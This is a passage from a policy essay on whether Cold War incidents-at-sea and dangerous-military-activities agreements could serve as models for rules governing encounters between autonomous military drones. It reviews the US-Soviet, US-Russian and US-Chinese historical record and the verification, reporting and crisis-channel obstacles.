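Parts of this have already been proposed. Shugart wants provisions for telling the other side that an uncrewed craft has "gone rogue". CNAS's *The US and 30 Other Nations Agree to Set Guardrails for Military AI* describes a non-binding declaration under which states should be able to deactivate systems that show "unintended behavior". An off switch doesn't work once the communications link is down, so a machine would also need a safe default, such as holding fire and leaving the area.

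The reporting duty would probably be the hardest to negotiate. A navy would be reluctant to tell a rival that it had lost control of an armed vessel and where the vessel was. But if it said nothing, the rival might reasonably assume that the vessel was attacking on orders.

### Objections

Inspecting software would not be a reliable way to check that a state was keeping such rules. No government will let a rival read the software in its weapons, and it could change the software the day after an inspection. Horowitz and Scharre argue that other states can still observe a machine's behaviour without seeing its code, for instance whether a drone keeps its distance from a ship.

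This reply works better for some rules than for others. Shugart's CNAS report lists a craft's movements, markings, broadcasts and everyday conduct as things a rival could verify. It lists whether a craft is autonomous, and how it is programmed to respond to an attack, as things a rival could not readily verify. This is a problem for Horowitz and Scharre, because their autonomy markings depend on the first and their shoot-second posture depends on the second. A rival can test a promise about how a drone will respond to an attack only by attacking it. Shugart also notes that a rival might deliberately provoke a drone to learn how it reacts, so relying on observation could encourage some of the harassment the rules are meant to prevent.

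Speed is another difficulty, because no radio procedure would help in a fight that lasted a few seconds. The Arms Control Association describes the fear of a "flash war", in which machines misread incoming data and a conflict gets out of control within seconds. It contrasts this with a false alarm in 1983, when a Soviet officer decided that a warning of American missiles was a computer error and did not report it as an attack.

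Rules written into the software could still help. Software could keep a minimum distance or obey a ban on simulated attacks without the two sides having to talk at the time, and much of the 1972 agreement consists of rules like these. But Horowitz and Scharre warn that even fairly simple algorithms can interact in unexpected ways, as they have in financial markets. Two drones could each follow a rule to fire only if attacked and still start a fight if one misclassified a collision as an attack. Requiring both to withdraw after a first exchange of fire would give people time to talk, though a commander might well object to leaving a fight that the other side seemed to have started.

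Finally, a government could order an attack and then blame the software. Governments can already blame a disobedient pilot or a nervous sentry, but a software fault may be a more believable excuse, and outsiders would find it very hard to disprove. Records from the machine would help only if the government had not altered them.

The best way to discourage false claims of malfunction is probably to require governments to report malfunctions when they happen. A government that claimed a malfunction it hadn't reported at the time would have broken the agreement, whether or not the software had failed. It could still send a false report before an attack, but doing so would reveal the weapon's location and permit the other side to destroy it.

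## Have such agreements been kept, and would states accept one on military AI?

### The 1972 agreement

The usual evidence that the 1972 agreement worked is a reported fall in incidents from 100 a year to 40 within two years. Pedrozo (2012), a former US Navy lawyer, gives these figures in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, but took them from a 2009 article by Eric McVadon, a retired American admiral, and doesn't explain what counted as an incident or who did the counting. The American scholar Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) also describes a substantial drop over the first decade, but gives no figures.

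Even if the numbers are right, the agreement may not explain the whole drop. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, describe an earlier marked decline, from late 1968 through 1969, and attribute it partly to American complaints. Incidents rose again in 1970, when the Soviet navy held an exercise with more than 200 vessels, so a comparison that starts from that peak exaggerates the agreement's effect. The two governments were also getting on better by 1972, and Soviet spy ships now worked off the American coasts, where the US Navy could harass them in return, so both navies had reasons to behave better even without the agreement.

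Better evidence comes from the years when relations were bad. Nearly 150 American and Soviet warships crowded into the eastern Mediterranean during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, and Pedrozo reports no serious incident between them. *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler 2022) describes a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the Americans accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in a week around the USS Harlan County, which was watching a Soviet exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed that month.

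The head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the Soviets might call a postponement a breach, and that the review was the proper place to complain about the Harlan County. The delegation went but declined the more lavish entertainment, and its hosts repeatedly pointed out that the Soviet navy hadn't invaded Afghanistan.

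Three years later John Lehman, the US secretary of the navy, said that when the Americans raised a pattern of Soviet harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". The Americans had also changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers after the Soviets complained. According to an American diplomat quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute, a Soviet admiral admitted at a review in the mid-1980s that one of his pilots had broken the agreement and said the man would be punished. These accounts come from people involved in the agreement, who may have been inclined to praise it. But they link specific complaints to specific changes, which the incident counts cannot do, and the annual meeting probably did as much good as the rules.

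The record since 2014 is worse. *Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro-Atlantic Area* (Kulesa, Frear and Raynova 2016) counts more than 60 incidents between Russian forces and those of NATO countries and their partners in the year after Russia annexed Crimea. In one, a Russian aircraft made 12 passes near the US destroyer Donald Cook in the Black Sea. In June 2019 a Russian destroyer and the US cruiser Chancellorsville came within about 50 metres of each other in the Philippine Sea. Each navy blamed the other, according to *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan 2020).

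Reviews nevertheless continued for several years. *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (Anthony, Su and Saalman, 2023) dates the most recent one to May 2021.

### The 1989 agreement

The 1989 agreement has left much less of a record. Kulesa and colleagues called it "relatively underused" in 2016. Washington and Moscow had never activated a Special Caution Area, and the Joint Military Commission had apparently met only twice in 26 years. The agreement requires a meeting at least once a year, so both governments seem to have failed to meet this requirement in most of those years.

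*Preventing Dangerous Military Incidents in Peacetime*, a paper published by the University of Maryland, nevertheless calls the execution of both agreements "largely successful". This is hard to test for the 1989 agreement, because a record of few aircraft straying across the border and few crews complaining about lasers could mean either that the procedures worked or that nobody needed them.

In October 2015, American and Russian aircraft were both flying combat missions over Syria. A Special Caution Area under the 1989 agreement would have been an obvious step, but the two militaries wrote a new memorandum instead. According to Kulesa and colleagues, it is understood to require a safe distance between aircraft and to specify radio frequencies, with a ground line for use if other methods failed. Russia insisted on keeping the text secret. Perhaps neither side wanted to describe Syria as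 "peacetime", or perhaps the officers found it easier to start afresh. They negotiated the memorandum quickly, which suggests that rivals can agree on rules when their forces are already in each other's way.

The following month, Turkish fighters shot down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border. Turkey had an agreement with Russia on incidents at sea but none like the 1989 agreement, which set out procedures for aircraft that stray over a border. Such procedures might not have saved the bomber. Turkish officials said the pilot had ignored several warnings, and Russian jets had entered the same area repeatedly in October.

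Few countries have copied the 1989 agreement. By 2016, twelve NATO members had agreements with Russia on incidents at sea, but only four had one on dangerous military activities: the United States, Canada, Greece and the Czech Republic. Canada signed shortly before the Soviet Union dissolved, Greece in 1993 and the Czech Republic in 2001. Outside NATO, China signed an agreement with Russia under the same title in July 1994. China has accepted rules of this kind before, but it did so while its relations with Russia were improving and the two countries were settling their border.

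Russia Matters, a Harvard project, listed both the 1972 and the 1989 agreements as in force in January 2020, and the US Navy reissued its instructions on them in 2021. Saradzhyan, who directs the project, has proposed that NATO and Russia negotiate their own version of the 1989 agreement. He also suggests using the agreement's clause on command networks as a starting point for rules on cyber incidents.

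### US-Russian contacts since 2014

Ryan (2026), a retired US Army officer who took part in many exchanges with the Russian military, recalls in *The U.S. and Russian Militaries Are Talking Again* that US European Command, the headquarters for American forces in Europe, listed about 100 events with the Russians in its annual plan in the 2000s. After the annexation of Crimea, the US and Russian navies stopped visiting each other's ports and the two militaries ended their officer exchanges. In 2021, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Washington cancelled the command's last dialogue activities. Ryan adds that senior officers still telephoned each other occasionally after 2021.

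On 5 February 2026 the United States and Russia agreed in Abu Dhabi to resume high-level military dialogue. AFP's *US, Russia agree to reestablish high-level military-to-military dialogue* (2026) notes that the Pentagon announced this hours after the expiry of New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' nuclear arsenals. According to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026), the restored channel connects General Alexus Grynkewich, head of European Command, with General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian General Staff. Under the 1989 agreement, reports of incidents instead go through the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs. Ryan thought the announcement was vague about who would run the dialogue, and expected it to help less than people hoped.

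The dialogue has not led to arms control talks. *俄副外长：俄美无双边军控对话* (王, 2026) reports that on 20 October Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov said there was no bilateral dialogue on arms control, only occasional meetings at international events. Ryabkov wanted American policy towards Russia to improve clearly first. He also objected to Washington picking out the strategic topics it currently needed, which suggests that Moscow would resist a separate negotiation on military AI.

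Emergency communication is working better. Three days later another deputy foreign minister, Alexander Grushko, said Russia and NATO had an emergency channel and used it when necessary (Рамазанов, 2026, *В МИД рассказали о канале экстренной связи между Россией и НАТО*).

### The US-China accords

The United States and China signed a Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in 1998. It set up regular meetings on safety but, unlike the 1972 agreement, had no detailed rules for captains and pilots. Redden and Saunders say the Americans wanted to use the meetings to work out such rules, while the Chinese wanted to discuss broader political and military issues.

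In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft about 70 miles off Hainan. The Chinese pilot was lost, and the American crew landed on the island, where China held them for 11 days. In March 2009 five Chinese vessels harassed the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship. Two of them, both cargo ships, tried to snag its sonar cable, then stopped in front of it and forced it into an emergency stop.

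A US-Chinese memorandum set rules of behaviour for meetings at sea in November 2014, and an annex added rules for aircraft in 2015. Dangerous encounters continued, and in December 2022 the United States complained that a Chinese fighter had flown within 20 feet of one of its aircraft over the South China Sea. The Pentagon later counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

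Redden and Saunders had already concluded in 2012 that the United States and China had enough rules at sea. China regarded American surveillance in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, as hostile and illegal, and it used the risk of a collision to discourage that surveillance. Better radio procedures do little to reduce that risk when pilots have orders to frighten the other crew.

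Pedrozo opposed a US-China version of the 1972 agreement partly because it would give the Chinese navy equal status with the American one. In 2012 he counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones. His objection is much weaker now that China has three carriers and sends its ships around the world.

Another was that a navy-to-navy agreement would not bind the coastguards, fisheries patrols and civilian boats that did most of the harassing. The 1989 agreement is a better model because it covers the US Coast Guard and the Soviet Border Troops. It would still not cover trawlers, and China might refuse to include even coastguards. Anthony and colleagues report that China resisted a 2016 proposal to extend a voluntary naval code to coastguards.

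Pedrozo also argued, correctly, that international collision regulations already told ships how to behave, but those regulations don't require two navies to meet every year and answer each other's complaints. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* argues for a new agreement, noting that similar encounters led the American and Soviet governments to negotiate theirs.

Pedrozo's most durable objection concerns distance. In the first round of talks on the 1972 agreement, the Soviet delegation demanded that ships and aircraft keep a fixed distance from each other, and the Americans refused. He expected Beijing to make the same demand to push American surveillance away from its coast. Russia raised the subject again in 2016.

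This is awkward for rules on autonomous systems, which would probably include a minimum distance. A captain can follow an instruction to stay "well clear", but a programmer eventually has to choose a number. Britain and Russia revised the safe distances in their own agreement in 2021, so agreement on specific distances is possible. Washington might accept a distance that applied only between uncrewed craft, since its crewed surveillance ships could keep operating where they do now.

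### Can rules restrain deliberate acts?

The strongest evidence that they can't comes from the Donald Cook incident. In a documentary shown on Russian television in 2015, the commander of Russia's Black Sea Fleet said the low passes were a deliberate show of resolve. But President Putin told the same film-maker that the decision had not been his, and called it "hooliganism" by commanders who hadn't informed him.

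Putin may have been lying to protect himself. If he was telling the truth, the fleet acted deliberately but without Moscow's authorisation. An agreement can help with such acts because it gives a government a standard to hold its own officers to, and complaints from the other side that it can act on.

Rules may also limit the damage once a confrontation has begun. A 1996 agreement between India and China forbids their troops from opening fire within two kilometres of the Line of Actual Control, their disputed border. On 15 June 2020, soldiers from both sides fought in the Galwan Valley with clubs, stones and fists. Twenty Indian soldiers died, and China later acknowledged four deaths among its own troops. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the Indian troops were carrying firearms but followed a long-standing practice, under the border agreements, of not using them in face-offs.

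The agreement didn't prevent the fight. It may have prevented a gun battle, which would probably have killed more people and been harder to stop. Fear of a larger war could have restrained the soldiers without any agreement, but soldiers who expect the other side not to shoot have less reason to shoot first. This applies only partly to drones, because an armed drone can't switch to a less deadly weapon such as a club. The nearest equivalent would be the areas Shugart proposes, where only unarmed drones would be allowed.

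Publicity can undo some of these benefits. The Soviet admiral who admitted his pilot's mistake did so in a private meeting. Experts whom Kulesa and colleagues interviewed worried that publicly shaming Russia over such incidents could weaken the channels for settling them. Drones make discretion harder because they normally film what happens to them. The Pentagon released the Reaper's video within two days of the 2023 collision.

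### Prospects for rules on military AI

The idea has drawn some Chinese interest. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States on military AI. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step set rules for encounters between American and Chinese drones.

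American and Chinese support for wider diplomacy on military AI has weakened. In 2023 both countries endorsed a call for responsible military use of AI at a summit in The Hague. China did not endorse the document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the declaration at the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Neither government now seems willing to accept even general, non-binding principles like these.

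But a government that refuses a declaration of principles might still accept rules for encounters. A military that signs a declaration agrees to restrict itself and gets few specific commitments from its rivals. Under an incidents agreement, each side's crews and machines are safer if the other side complies.

The UN talks on autonomous weapons are also a poor guide to whether states would accept a 1989-style agreement on military AI. They proceed by consensus, so any participating state can block a text, and they deal mainly with whether such weapons can comply with the laws of war. China has proposed banning only a narrow class of autonomous weapons, defined partly by being impossible to stop after launch. Most of the drones likely to meet over the South China Sea would fall outside that definition.

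Crisis channels may be a bigger obstacle. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. Anthony and colleagues doubt that the hotlines between China and its South East Asian neighbours would work in a crisis, because these lines have reportedly played no major part in the incidents since 2016. According to Redden and Saunders, Chinese leaders also tend to see the risk of escalation as manageable, so they have less reason to answer. A rule requiring a navy to report a runaway drone at once would depend on the other side answering.

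Verification might be easier, because rules about visible behaviour would require little transparency. Chinese officials have long been wary of transparency because they think it favours the stronger military.

In 2012, Redden and Saunders thought that the conditions behind the 1972 agreement were largely missing between the United States and China, but might develop within 10 to 15 years, between 2022 and 2027, as China's navy grew and its interests spread. The navy has grown as they expected, and its ships now operate near other countries' coasts, where they too could benefit from rules against harassment. Political relations have been slower to improve than they were between the United States and the Soviet Union before the 1972 agreement, which that improvement helped bring about.

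They also report that during the negotiations, a Soviet interpreter privately told the Americans that Moscow had accepted their offer of talks because Soviet naval leaders worried about their own young captains. Some of these captains, the interpreter said, lacked the maturity or ship-handling skills for command. An admiral today might have similar doubts about a fleet of drones whose software has never been used near a rival's drones at sea.
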